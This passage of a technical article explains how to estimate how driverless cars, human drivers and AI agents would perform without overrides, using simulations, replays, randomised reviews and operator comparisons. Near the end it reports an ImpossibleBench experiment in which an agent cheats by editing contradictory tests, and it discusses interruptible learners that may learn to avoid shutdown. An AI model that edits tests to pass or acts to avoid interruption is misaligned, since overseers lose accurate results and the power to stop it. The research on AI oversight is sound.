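In *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues counted every contact in the first million driverless miles, including minor ones. The latest figures cover crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. Both can be compared with the 2020 study, but the two comparisons support opposite conclusions.

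| Rate per million miles | 2020 study, real and simulated | Later driverless driving |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 7.6 | 20 (first million miles) |
| Crashes that set off an airbag | 1.3 | 0.30 (Phoenix, to June 2026) |

The 2020 study's results look too optimistic on the first measure and too pessimistic on the second. The differences are too large to be due to chance alone, but neither comparison is a fair test of the simulations.

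The first million driverless miles were in parts of California and Arizona, while the 2020 study covers only part of the Phoenix area. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) says that comparisons between self-driving systems should account for road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and time of day. In the latest figures, Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury is 0.52 per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles, which shows how much location can matter.

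The simulations used 2019 software, while most of the driverless miles were driven much later. Five of the eight airbag-level contacts in the 2020 study were angled collisions (four of them simulated), a rate of about 0.8 per million miles. In the driverless record to June 2026, only 12 of the 79 airbag crashes were collisions between vehicles at intersections, or about 0.04 per million miles. The software may have become much better at junctions, or the simulations may have included collisions that other drivers would have avoided, but these figures aren't enough to tell which.

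The figures define crashes and airbag deployments differently. In Waymo's first million driverless miles, 40% of the contacts were related to parking, and 55% happened while the Waymo car was stationary. The latest figures leave out crashes in which the Waymo car was parked in a proper space or nothing touched it. Airbag deployments in the 2020 simulations were predictions, which for front airbags depended on whether the impact would change a vehicle's speed by at least 10 miles per hour.

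The driverless record is also somewhat inconsistent. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in three cities up to October 2023. The latest figure is 0.67 across five cities. Different roads and traffic may explain the rise, and Waymo (2025) notes that the federal crash-reporting order changed in June 2025.

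A fair test would run the same software on the same roads, first with operators and simulations and then without operators, and count contacts the same way both times. If the true rate were 7.6 per million miles, measuring it to within 25% would take about 8 million driverless miles. Kusano and colleagues' data contain only 7.14 million, up to October 2023. By the time a company has driven enough miles to check an old estimate, it will usually have replaced the software that the estimate described.

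### Allowing for different reactions

A model with one response per situation can be badly wrong even if the response is typical. Suppose a simulated car pulls out and stops in front of another car travelling at 15 metres per second. The other driver takes $\tau$ seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the cars start $d$ metres apart, the driver stops in time when

$$15\,\tau + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 7} \le d.$$

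At a distance of 35 metres, the driver has to react within 1.26 seconds. The reaction times below are invented.

| Reaction time | Share of drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 30% | Stops in time |
| 1.1 s | 40% | Stops in time |
| 1.4 s | 20% | Hits the car at 5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 10% | Hits the car at 12 m/s |

A model that uses the average reaction time of 1.16 seconds predicts no collision, although 30% of drivers would hit the car. At 32 metres, the same model predicts a collision, although 30% of drivers would avoid one. These errors may partly cancel over many conflicts, depending on how many conflicts fall on each side of the threshold.

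Roy-Singh and colleagues at the self-driving company Nuro simulate a range of reactions instead. They sort each conflict into one of 32 types, identify who started it, and find the earliest moment the other party could have noticed. They then simulate reactions with different delays and braking, and weight each outcome by its probability. In one example, a driver meets a cyclist crossing at a junction, with a 20% chance of injury, a 30% chance of property damage and a 50% chance of no collision. They call these probabilities fractional collisions and add them up over many conflicts to get an expected total.

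The method was tested on more than 300 collisions and near-collisions between road users. In 82 scenes from SHRP2, a study of volunteers driving instrumented cars, it predicted 17.15 collisions, and 17 had occurred. A control model in which nobody reacts predicted 34.

The method is less accurate than this match suggests. It predicted 12.6 collisions in the 17 scenes that had one and 4.6 in the 65 that did not, so the total was right because the errors cancelled. The match also depended on the mix of scenes. Roy-Singh and colleagues chose about four near-collisions for each collision, aiming for a realistic spread of drivers, but the database had 497 near-collisions and only 33 collisions of the relevant kinds. If the remaining scenes resembled the chosen ones, the method would predict about 59 collisions for the whole set, nearly twice the real number. The excess would be smaller if the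 remaining near-collisions were milder, which they may have been.

In a second set of scenes, from dashboard cameras, they predicted 79 collisions when 131 had occurred. They attribute the shortfall partly to the high proportion of collisions in the footage they bought. Drivers who crashed had often reacted later than average, so a model of the whole population would probably predict fewer crashes than occurred.

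None of these scenes involved a safety driver overriding software. Roy-Singh and colleagues considered their own test data unsuitable for checking the method because safety drivers react unusually fast and disengagements interrupt the most interesting part of the scene.

They also replayed 250,000 miles of recorded driving with one version of Nuro's software. The software started six conflicts that had some risk of a collision. Together, these came to an expected 0.4 collisions with injuries and 1.7 with property damage. Other road users started another 376 conflicts, and the modelled human drivers would have done better than the software in 13 of these.

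These totals may be too high because the other driver in the simulation repeats the recorded behavior, and so may speed up just after the simulated car has created a danger that didn't exist in reality. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept this possible overestimate because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a fault. That makes sense for finding faults, but an estimate of the unaided value needs overestimates and underestimates to balance.

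Waymo and Nuro each studied their own cars, using proprietary models that outsiders can't run. But Waymo published descriptions and diagrams of its most severe simulated contacts, so other researchers can at least judge whether its assumptions about them are reasonable.

### When the overridden controller is a person

Driver assistance reverses the roles, with a system such as automatic emergency braking overriding a human driver. The evaluator wants to know how often the driver would have crashed without it. A simulator can restore the car's position but not the driver's state of attention, so it has to use a model of the driver.

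The override gives some information about that driver's reaction time. Suppose the same driver is 35 metres from a stopped car, and the system brakes one second after the danger appears, before the driver has reacted. This rules out a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, leaving the 70% of drivers who take longer. The 30% of all drivers who would have crashed are all in this slower group, so the chance of a crash without the system is $30/70$, or 43%. An evaluator who used the reaction times of all drivers would estimate 30% and underestimate how much the system helped.

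The selection problem also arises here, because the system overrides drivers who react more slowly than average, and a model of the average driver doesn't represent them. A rollout avoids the problem only if the evaluator can re-run the actual controller rather than a model of it.

Modelled drivers can perform very differently from real ones. In 205 of Roy-Singh and colleagues' scenes, the original drivers had 103 collisions, while the modelled drivers would have had 68. Their main model assumes that drivers are unimpaired and looking at the conflict, and they model inattention separately. The scenes included many collisions by design. Both the assumption and the choice of scenes could make the modelled drivers look better than the real ones.

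Data from professional test drivers would make the problem worse. Schwall and colleagues expect Waymo's operators to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, because they have good driving records and extra training, and their only task is to watch for trouble.

A chess player whose moves an assistant replaces is easier to model. The evaluator can restore the board position exactly, and Narayanan and colleagues had records of millions of games to learn from. But the model describes similar players in general, and this player may have been tired or short of time when the assistant stepped in.

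### Restarting software agents

Software agents are easier to re-run than cars or people, at least in principle, because the evaluator can save a copy of everything and restart from it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries. To restore a run, the researchers repeat every recorded action from the start and check that each response from the shop is identical to the original.

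In one part of the test, a second AI model supervises the agent. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor sees the run so far and may replace the action, but only once per run. The researchers then continue the run five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's own action. The second set, which they call a placebo, is also a set of counterfactual rollouts, since it shows how often the agent would have succeeded without the override.

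The study tested five supervisors on 62 runs in which the agent had failed and 25 in which it had succeeded. The supervisors intervened in nearly all of the failing runs and raised the success rate there by 31 to 46 percentage points. Together, they also intervened 17 times in the runs that had succeeded, which made almost no difference. Without the placebo, it would have been hard to tell the useful overrides from the needless ones.

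#### Repeated sampling

A language-model agent can act differently each time it starts from the same state, so its original result is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Before choosing runs for the benchmark, Canale and Soulis restarted 65 successful ones from just before the first irreversible action. Only 41 succeeded again in at least four out of five attempts. Their strongest agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the restarts from three of its failed runs, even though it had failed each of these tasks at least twice in three attempts.

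Canale and Soulis left such unstable runs out of the benchmark because they wanted clear failures to repair. An evaluator estimating the unaided value has to include them, since they are part of what the agent does alone.

The restart must also happen at the moment of override. In the 62 failing runs, restarting just before the first irreversible action succeeded 3.5% of the time, while restarting at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Part of the gap arises because Canale and Soulis selected runs that rarely succeeded when restarted just before that action. Later restarts probably also benefit from work the agent has already done correctly.

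When the aim is an average, it is better to replay many runs once than a few runs many times. If the evaluator replays $n$ randomly chosen overridden runs, with $m$ continuations of each, the variance of the estimate of $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\bigr]}{m}\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that run $i$ succeeds from the moment of override. In the first constructed example, replaying 100 of the operator's runs once gives a standard error of about 0.048. Replaying 20 runs five times each costs the same but gives about 0.063. Repeated continuations are more useful for studying a particular override. Even then, they estimate how often a fresh attempt would succeed, which is different from asking what would have happened with the same chance events ("Whether one particular run would have succeeded unaided").

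Engineers must choose the runs to replay at random. If they replay only the overrides that look serious, they reintroduce a selection effect that the rollouts would otherwise have removed.

#### Services that have changed

Most useful agents depend on things outside the saved copy. An agent that booked a flight last week would find different prices and seats if it tried again today. The evaluator could feed it the recorded responses, but only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If it searches for a different date, there is no recorded response. This is the same problem as pose divergence, and the solution is similar, which is to build a simulated booking service that can respond to new requests.

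Canale and Soulis avoid the problem because their entire shop is a program whose responses depend only on its current state and the agent's request. They suggest that the method would also work on databases or virtual machines, but they haven't shown this.

A restart months later may also use a different controller from the original, because companies update the models they offer over the internet. Canale and Soulis took 66% of their failing runs from agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged.

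#### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer, and re-running the agent on the real system could send another. The evaluator needs a copy of the system that doesn't deliver emails or pay out refunds. This copy is enough if the task ends with the agent's action, but if the customer would have replied, the evaluator has to invent the reply, just as Waymo has to model other drivers.

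It helps to save the state just before each irreversible action, whether or not anyone overrides it. If the log contains only the actions, the evaluator has to reconstruct the state by repeating them, which works only if every service responds as it did the first time.

#### Other replay methods

Canale and Soulis describe several other methods from 2026. SymTrace reconstructs a run from its logs up to a chosen point and regenerates the rest. On its own set of failures, unguided reruns succeeded only 6.9% of the time. Causal Agent Replay changes one step and re-runs the agent with the same random policy, but its author has validated it only on synthetic models. CausalFlow and REFLECT replay runs to test whether changing a suspected mistake fixes the outcome.

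These methods are meant to diagnose why agents fail, so they mostly start from failed runs. To estimate the unaided value, an evaluator must start from overridden runs, including those where the override was needless. The difference between 6.9% and 27.7% also suggests that an evaluator can't reuse another study's recovery rate, because the rate depends on the agent, the tasks and the point of restart.

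### How simulator error affects the estimate

An error in the simulator's estimate of $r$ shifts the overall estimate in proportion to the share of runs with an override. In the first constructed example, a simulator that is 5 percentage points too optimistic raises the estimate from 0.625 to 0.648. This is a much smaller error than dropping the operator's runs, which gives 0.832.

The same simulator could be useless for rare failures. With about 29,000 disengagements, a simulator that wrongly predicted a contact after 0.1% of the harmless ones would add about 29 contacts, as many as Waymo's simulations produced in total. A simulator that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore double the estimated number of collisions that operators prevented. A simulator could also miss half of the real dangers and still be right about nearly every disengagement.

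In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict what a car would see next and how much reward it would get, and another to recognise crashes. Whenever a person had taken over the steering, they used these models to predict what would have happened over the next four steps if the software had stayed in control.

The crash model was right 93% of the time in its training environment, but only 83% of the time in a new one. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all four steps right less than half the time in the new environment. The average error in the predicted reward also doubled, from 0.06 to 0.12 per step. In one example, the person earned a total reward of 2.22 and the models predicted 2.04 for the software. If the models underestimated the software's reward by 0.06 at each of the four steps, the software would have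 outperformed the person.

Sygkounas and colleagues checked their method by measuring how often it agreed that the person's intervention was better, which it did in 94.2% of cases. A method that always favoured the person would also score well, so this doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. The driving took place in a simulator, so putting the software back in control at the same moments would have been a stronger test, but they don't report doing this.

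A learned model is also likely to be weakest where operators always intervene, such as when the car misreads a red light, because its training log contains no examples of the car driving on. A physics-based simulator can calculate where the car would go, but it still needs a realistic model of how crossing drivers would react, and the log has no examples of those reactions either.

To test a simulator, the evaluator can start rollouts partway through runs that nobody overrode and compare the predicted results with the real ones. The doubly robust estimator can then use the simulator as its outcome model and correct the predictions using these differences.

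In the first constructed example, that correction works only if the log records difficulty. Otherwise, the few hard runs that were not overridden are mixed in with many easy ones, and a simulator that is accurate on easy runs will look more accurate overall than it is. For a test car, the equivalent check would mostly use quiet stretches of road, where nearly any simulator would correctly predict that nothing happens.

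## Randomising when to intervene

Hidden difficulty spoils the simulator check because the operator chooses which runs to leave alone. Suppose the runs in the first constructed example were chosen by coin flip instead, so that the operator took over in about half of them regardless of difficulty. The original controller would keep about 250 easy runs and 250 hard ones, and would succeed on average in 312.5 of these 500, or 62.5%. This is the unaided value, and the evaluator can calculate it without knowing which runs were hard.

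Sequential ignorability holds here because the coin flip is unrelated to anything about the run, logged or not. The chance of intervening doesn't have to be one half or the same in every case. Software could send 80% of large refunds and 20% of small ones for review, as long as it draws at random and logs the probability it used. The evaluator then knows $g$ exactly and doesn't have to model the operator.

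### Randomising runs or single decisions

In the simplest experiment, one coin flip per run decides whether anyone may override the original controller during that run. The average outcome of the runs without overriding directly estimates the unaided value, and the average outcome of the runs where overriding is allowed directly estimates the assisted value.

The alternative is to randomise again at every decision within a run, which health researchers call a micro-randomised trial. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes one for HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to move more. Five times a day for 42 days, the app chose at random between suggesting a walk (30%), suggesting a shorter break from sitting (30%) and doing nothing (40%). The researchers then counted each person's steps over the next 30 minutes.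 Each participant contributed up to 210 randomised decisions, whereas an ordinary trial would have randomised each person once.

BariFit, a trial of support after weight-loss surgery, randomised text-message suggestions and reminders repeatedly. But it assigned each person only once to a plan with or without rest days, because the researchers wanted to compare strategies that people followed for the whole 120 days. "Never override" is also a strategy for the whole run, so by the same reasoning the natural way to measure the unaided value is to randomise whole runs. Randomising single decisions is better for finding out which overrides help.

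An experiment can randomise whole participants first and then randomise when each of them receives an intervention. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a trial protocol for an app for people with chronic pain, starts with a four-week trial that randomises whole participants. The results help to set the randomisation probabilities for a 12-week micro-randomised trial.

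HeartSteps also shows a danger of judging interventions by their immediate effects. Qian and colleagues point out that someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later in the day. In shared control, an override can fix the immediate problem without making the run more likely to succeed, so the final outcome is the safer measure.

### An experiment with AI agents

Sawarni and colleagues, at Stanford University, randomised individual decisions and scored final outcomes. Their main test used τ-bench Retail, in which an AI agent handles orders for simulated customers of an online shop. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, their software froze the proposal and either sent it for review or executed it directly, each with probability one half.

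The reviewer was another AI model, GPT-6 Luna. It could see the conversation and the shop's policies but couldn't query the database. It could approve the proposal, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer. Two agents were tested, one using GPT-5 nano and the other using Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent attempted 114 tasks from the benchmark and 114 variants of them ten times, for a total of 2,280 randomised runs per agent.

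They estimated the three quantities described at the start, which need some notation. Let $k$ be a rule for deciding later reviews, and let $Y_t(a;k)$ be the outcome if the decision at step $t$ is reviewed ($a=1$) or not ($a=0$) and later reviews follow $k$. The effect of one review after history $h$ is

$$\delta(h;k) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_t(1;k) - Y_t(0;k) \mid H_t = h\bigr].$$

Statisticians call this a blip. Setting $k$ to the experiment's own randomisation rule gives the first quantity, and setting it to "never review" gives the second. The third quantity, $V_k - V_0$, is the gain from using $k$ throughout the run.

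An invented example shows how much these can differ. An agent makes three tool calls per run. In 40% of runs it misunderstands the task and will fail without review, so its unaided value is 0.6. Reviewing any one of the three calls would correct the misunderstanding.

| Quantity | With review | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the first call, later reviews random | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
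| Reviewing the first call, no later reviews | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reviewing every call, compared with never reviewing | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The first difference is small because a later review would usually catch the misunderstanding anyway. It also depends on the chance of later reviews. If each later call had a 10% chance of review instead of 50%, the first review would be worth 0.32. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) calls such quantities causal excursion effects, because they measure the effect of briefly departing from the trial's randomising policy. They can help engineers decide whether to review a certain kind of call more or less often than the experiment did, but they don't show what would happen with no reviews at all.

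### Why the experiment still needs a model

The first quantity is fairly easy to estimate because about half of all decisions were reviewed. Sawarni and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator with the known probability of review.

The other two quantities are harder to estimate because so few runs go entirely without review. If every run had ten decision points, the agent would work alone throughout in only one run in 1,024, or about two of the 2,280. Randomisation removes the confounding, but longer runs are still less likely to go unreviewed.

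To get round this, Sawarni and colleagues used structural nested mean models, which describe how much each intervention changes the expected outcome and leave the rest of the run unmodelled. They fitted these by g-estimation, adapting a method from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (2020). The evaluator estimates the effect of the last intervention, subtracts it from the outcomes of the runs that had it, then repeats these steps for the intervention before.

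In the three-call example, the evaluator starts with runs that had no review of the first two calls. All of those with a review of the third call succeed, compared with 60% of those without, so that review is worth 0.4. The evaluator subtracts 0.4 from the outcome of each run that had it. The average outcome is now what it would have been without that review, so the evaluator can compare runs with and without a review of the second call. That review is also worth 0.4, as is a review of the first call, and any review after a run's first review adds nothing.

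The unaided value is the average outcome minus the effects of all the reviews that took place:

$$V_0 = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[Y - \sum_t A_t\,\delta(H_t;0)\Bigr],$$

where $\delta(h;0)$ is the effect of a review with none afterwards. With the coin in place, the agent succeeds in 95% of runs. The reviews account for an average of 0.35 per run, which leaves 0.60, the correct answer. The calculation uses every run, whereas importance sampling would use only the one in eight that had no review.

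However, the estimates are consistent only if the model correctly specifies how the effect depends on the history (*Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation*, 2025). Suppose the evaluator in the example assumes that reviewing a given call always has the same effect, whatever happened earlier. The fitted effects are then 0.10 for each call, and the estimated unaided value is $0.95 - 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.80$. That is 20 percentage points too high, even with fair coins and unlimited data.

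Sawarni and colleagues' model for τ-bench Retail has 24 inputs, including which tools the agent proposes to use, whether an earlier call returned an error and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. The effects can differ between four phases of the run, such as before and after the agent has identified the customer. But the inputs don't distinguish a run in which the reviewer approved the earlier calls from one that had no reviews. That distinction would matter in the three-call example, because an approval shows that the agent has understood the task and needs no more help. Their model for a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, does include whether an earlier review took place.

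### What the experiment found

For GPT-5 nano, reviews improved the success rate on τ-bench Retail both for calls that read information and for calls that changed it. Reviewing order cancellations and item changes helped, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read information made almost no difference on average, but reviewing requests for a customer's account details helped.

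To test the model, the researchers compared its predictions with direct measurements for GPT-5 nano. They chose nine policies, each of which reviewed every call of one kind and nothing else, and ran each policy 456 times. Both methods showed a gain from every policy. The direct estimate fell within the model's 95% confidence interval for eight policies, and the two methods' intervals overlapped for all nine.

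This is encouraging, but the test could miss errors of several percentage points. With 456 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, and the gain also depends on the success rate measured when never reviewing. The nine comparisons also aren't independent, because the model's gains all subtract the same estimate of the unaided value. An error in that estimate would shift all nine together.

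There were 4,104 direct runs, compared with 2,280 for the randomised experiment. The main attraction of randomising single decisions is that the results can also be used to evaluate policies that nobody has tried. An evaluator who only wants the unaided value of an agent like this one should run it without a reviewer.

In ToolSandbox, agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, and the score gives partial credit. Each agent completed 3,096 runs, and the researchers estimated the effect of reviewing each of 49 overlapping groups of calls across 33 tools. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls involving time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

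The timestamp result could easily be luck. If reviews had no effect on any of the 33 tools and the estimates were independent, there would be a nearly even chance of at least one result this far from zero. Sawarni and colleagues warn that their intervals don't allow for multiple comparisons, and suggest confirming promising results in separate trials, with the comparison chosen in advance. They also chose the structure of their ToolSandbox effect model after inspecting diagnostics, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty this adds.

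Their third experiment randomised interventions designed to do harm. In ImpossibleBench, some coding problems come with contradictory tests, so an agent may cheat by editing the tests. After a failed attempt, Qwen3.5 Flash received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to cheat. When at least 80% of the tests were passing, the note encouraging cheating raised the rate of detected violations by 5.7 percentage points (2.3 to 9.2). When fewer than half were passing, the effect was 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2). Because the same intervention can have very different effects at different moments, an evaluator can't subtract one average effect from every overridden run.

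Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their estimates for unreviewed runs and for whole policies rely on effect models whose inputs they designed by hand. They tested relatively small agents on benchmarks that may already be easy for the strongest models. They also randomise only at clearly defined points, such as tool calls, whereas a human supervisor might step in because an agent sounds too sure of itself.

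The gains also depend on the reviewer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents and found that they ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people missed defects as on tasks where people caught them. A human reviewer might therefore add much less than GPT-6 Luna did. But the unaided value doesn't depend on the reviewer, so repeating the experiment with a different reviewer should give the same estimate of it. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the effect model.

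### When withholding an override is too dangerous

It would be too dangerous to randomise whether a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian. The HeartSteps app had a milder version of this problem, since a notification could distract someone at the wheel, so it sent none when the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving. Qian and colleagues note that the data can then inform only apps that follow the same rule.

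Likewise, a company could let safety drivers make every emergency takeover and randomise only the rest. This would measure how the software performs with emergency takeovers in place, not its unaided value. In the first constructed example, suppose 50 of the 450 runs the operator wants to take over are too dangerous to leave to the original controller, which would succeed in only 5 of them. A coin flip decides who controls the other 400. The evaluator can then estimate that the original controller would succeed in 620 of the 950 less dangerous runs, so the unaided value lies between 0.62 and 0.67. Without the coin flip, the range was 0.4575 to 0.9075.

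The operator has to declare a run too dangerous to randomise before seeing the result of the coin flip that decides whether to intervene. If operators can reject the result afterwards, they will do so when they expect trouble, which reintroduces the confounding.

This approach works well if most failures are harmless, as they might be for a robot that sorts parcels. It is of little use for a test car, because most of the crashes the evaluator wants to count would happen in emergencies, when nobody can randomise whether the driver takes over.

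The evaluator needs to know how the original controller performs in runs that the operator would have taken over, which can be observed by withholding some overrides at random. Adding overrides at random may seem safer, but it only shows how the operator performs in runs that the original controller would otherwise have kept.

A sandbox removes most of the danger. In the simulated shop that Canale and Soulis built, a wrong refund costs nobody any money. They tell the supervising model that interrupting a run that would have succeeded counts against it, as does letting a mistake through. Real supervisors face different consequences and would intervene at different times, but this wouldn't bias an experiment in which a coin flip determines whether to intervene. The result would still describe performance in the sandbox, where customers and prices may not behave as they do outside.

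If failures are tolerable, engineers can also choose some runs at random to go ahead without overrides. If they randomise individual decisions instead, they can intervene less often. With a 10% chance of review at each of ten decisions, about 35% of runs would have no review. That is nearly 800 of 2,280 runs, compared with about two when the chance is 50%. Rarer reviews, however, provide less evidence about the effect of reviewing any particular kind of decision.

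### Using differences between operators

Assigning an intervention doesn't guarantee that it happens. In a pilot for HeartSteps, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or a coat pocket. Comparing people who saw a suggestion with those who didn't would bring back confounding, since people who keep their phones within reach may differ in other ways. The random assignment is still useful as an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of an intervention but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

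Instruments can also arise without an experiment. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains how economists use differences between officials who make the same kind of decision. If the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners grant more patents than others, comparing examiners can reveal the effect of a patent. Safety drivers on a rota may allow the same kind of comparison, because some are quicker to take over than others.

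Suppose each run in the first constructed example is randomly assigned to one of two operators. The cautious operator behaves as before, intervening in 10% of easy runs and 80% of hard ones. The relaxed operator intervenes in 5% of easy runs and 50% of hard ones. Both succeed in 90% of the runs they take over, and the log doesn't record difficulty.

| Per 1,000 runs | Relaxed operator | Cautious operator |
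|---|---|---|
| Runs overridden | 275 | 450 |
| Successes without an override | 526.25 | 457.5 |
| All successes | 773.75 | 862.5 |

The cautious operator overrides 175 more runs than the relaxed operator and achieves 88.75 more successes, so each extra override adds 0.51 successes on average. A simple comparison of overridden runs with the others had suggested a benefit of only 7 percentage points for the cautious operator. The evaluator can also see that the original controller succeeded in 68.75 (39%) of the extra 175 runs that the relaxed operator left alone.

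These figures rest on four assumptions.

Random assignment requires that the rota not give one operator harder runs than another. Patent examiners specialise by technology, so researchers compare only examiners in the same specialist group. An evaluator might similarly compare only operators who cover the same routes at the same times of day.

The exclusion assumption is that the choice of operator affects the outcome only through whether an override happens. This is doubtful for the estimated benefit, 0.51, because operators may also differ in how well they drive after taking over. It is more plausible for the 39% figure, which comes entirely from runs in which the operator did nothing.

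**Relevance** requires that operators differ in how often they take over. When there are many operators with few runs each, some will look cautious by chance, and the standard estimate is biased towards the confounded comparison. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend calculating each operator's tendency to intervene using all runs except the one being analysed.

**Monotonicity.** The cautious operator must take over every run that the relaxed one would. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) states the equivalent condition for courts, that a lenient judge would release any defendant whom a stricter judge releases. The assumption fails if operators notice different things, so that each sometimes takes over when the other wouldn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research finding that differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency among radiologists.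 They also cite evidence that judges on panels sometimes ranked cases differently, but not by enough to cause substantial bias. Spotting trouble on the road seems closer to reading a scan than to sentencing, so there is reason to doubt the assumption for driving.

Even if all four hold, the results describe only the disputed runs, which one operator would take over and the other would leave alone. They don't cover the 275 runs that even the relaxed operator takes over. From that operator's record alone, the unaided value could be anywhere from 0.526 to 0.801. To narrow the range further without more assumptions, the company would need an operator who intervenes even less.

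Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, go further by adding an assumption, and extend the method to long sequences of decisions. They studied adverts on a short-video platform, where rivals' hidden bidding strategies affected both which advert people saw and which app they downloaded. Their instrument was whether the company chose to bid. With one decision per run and no recorded features, their formula amounts to drawing a straight line through the two operators' results and extending it to an override rate of zero:

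$$V_0 = \frac{0.45 \times 0.77375 - 0.275 \times 0.8625}{0.45 - 0.275} = 0.634.$$

This is close to the true 0.625, but the estimate relies on the assumption that the hidden factor doesn't change how much the intervention helps. That assumption is false in the example, where an override adds 60 percentage points on hard runs and takes away 5 on easy ones. The estimate is close only because the disputed runs happen to contain nearly the same mix of easy and hard runs as those that both operators would take.

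Real operators are more likely to agree about the worst cases. If the original controller would have failed all 275 runs that the relaxed operator takes over, the log could be the same and the formula would still give 0.634, but the true unaided value would be 0.526.

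## When overrides change the original controller

If a coin flip decides which runs are left alone, those runs are a fair sample of all runs. But the controller in them may differ from the one that would exist without overrides. An AI agent may have learned from a correction a few steps earlier, rescues may have shaped how a robot learned, and a driver may take more risks because the car can brake by itself. Consistency can then fail, meaning a run without an override doesn't go as it would with no operator present.

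### Corrections that stay in the history

A language-model agent chooses each action after reading the record of the run, which can include earlier corrections. Suppose a reviewer fixes the date format in an agent's first tool call, and the agent copies the corrected format in the next five. The log contains one override and five correct calls with no override, but without the reviewer the agent would have got all six wrong.

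Corrections can also make the rest of a run worse. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), an agent using the language model Qwen succeeded on 57.0% of tasks from the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA when left alone. Its success rate fell to 48.3% with interventions at a random 20% of steps, and to 41.7% at a random 50%. A trained critic that chose when to intervene did only slightly better than a simple rule that intervened equally often (51.0% against 49.0%), which suggests that most of the harm came from the disruption itself. Timing still seemed to matter a little, since the agent succeeded on 53.0% of tasks when interventions were allowed only after the fifth step.

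Judging the first agent by its later calls would overrate it, and judging the Qwen agent by what it did after an intervention would probably underrate it. Importance sampling avoids both errors because it uses only runs, or parts of runs, that no override has yet affected. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids them only if its description of each situation includes the corrections the agent has seen.

Some agents also keep notes from one run to the next. A correction on Monday can then improve a run on Tuesday that nobody overrides, so randomising runs no longer isolates what the agent can do alone. The evaluator could clear the notes between runs, or keep a separate copy of the agent that never receives corrections.

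### How learning rules respond to overrides

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

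Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many rules keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and move it towards a target after each step. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, use these targets:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \quad \text{(Q-learning)}, \qquad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}) \quad \text{(Sarsa)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that actually follows. Q-learning bases the value of being outside on the best action available there, carrying a box, even if someone is about to shut the robot down. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so shutdowns lower its estimate of the value of going outside.

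Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from eventually acting in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it if its update target uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. The learner also has to keep exploring, so in their setup it may at first ignore some presses of the stop button, but the probability that it complies rises towards 1.

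Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to many other kinds of override (RL is short for reinforcement learning). They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in which the current state and action determine the reward and the chance of reaching each next state. Their modified-action version adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. For an operator with policy $\mu$ who takes over with probability $g(s)$,

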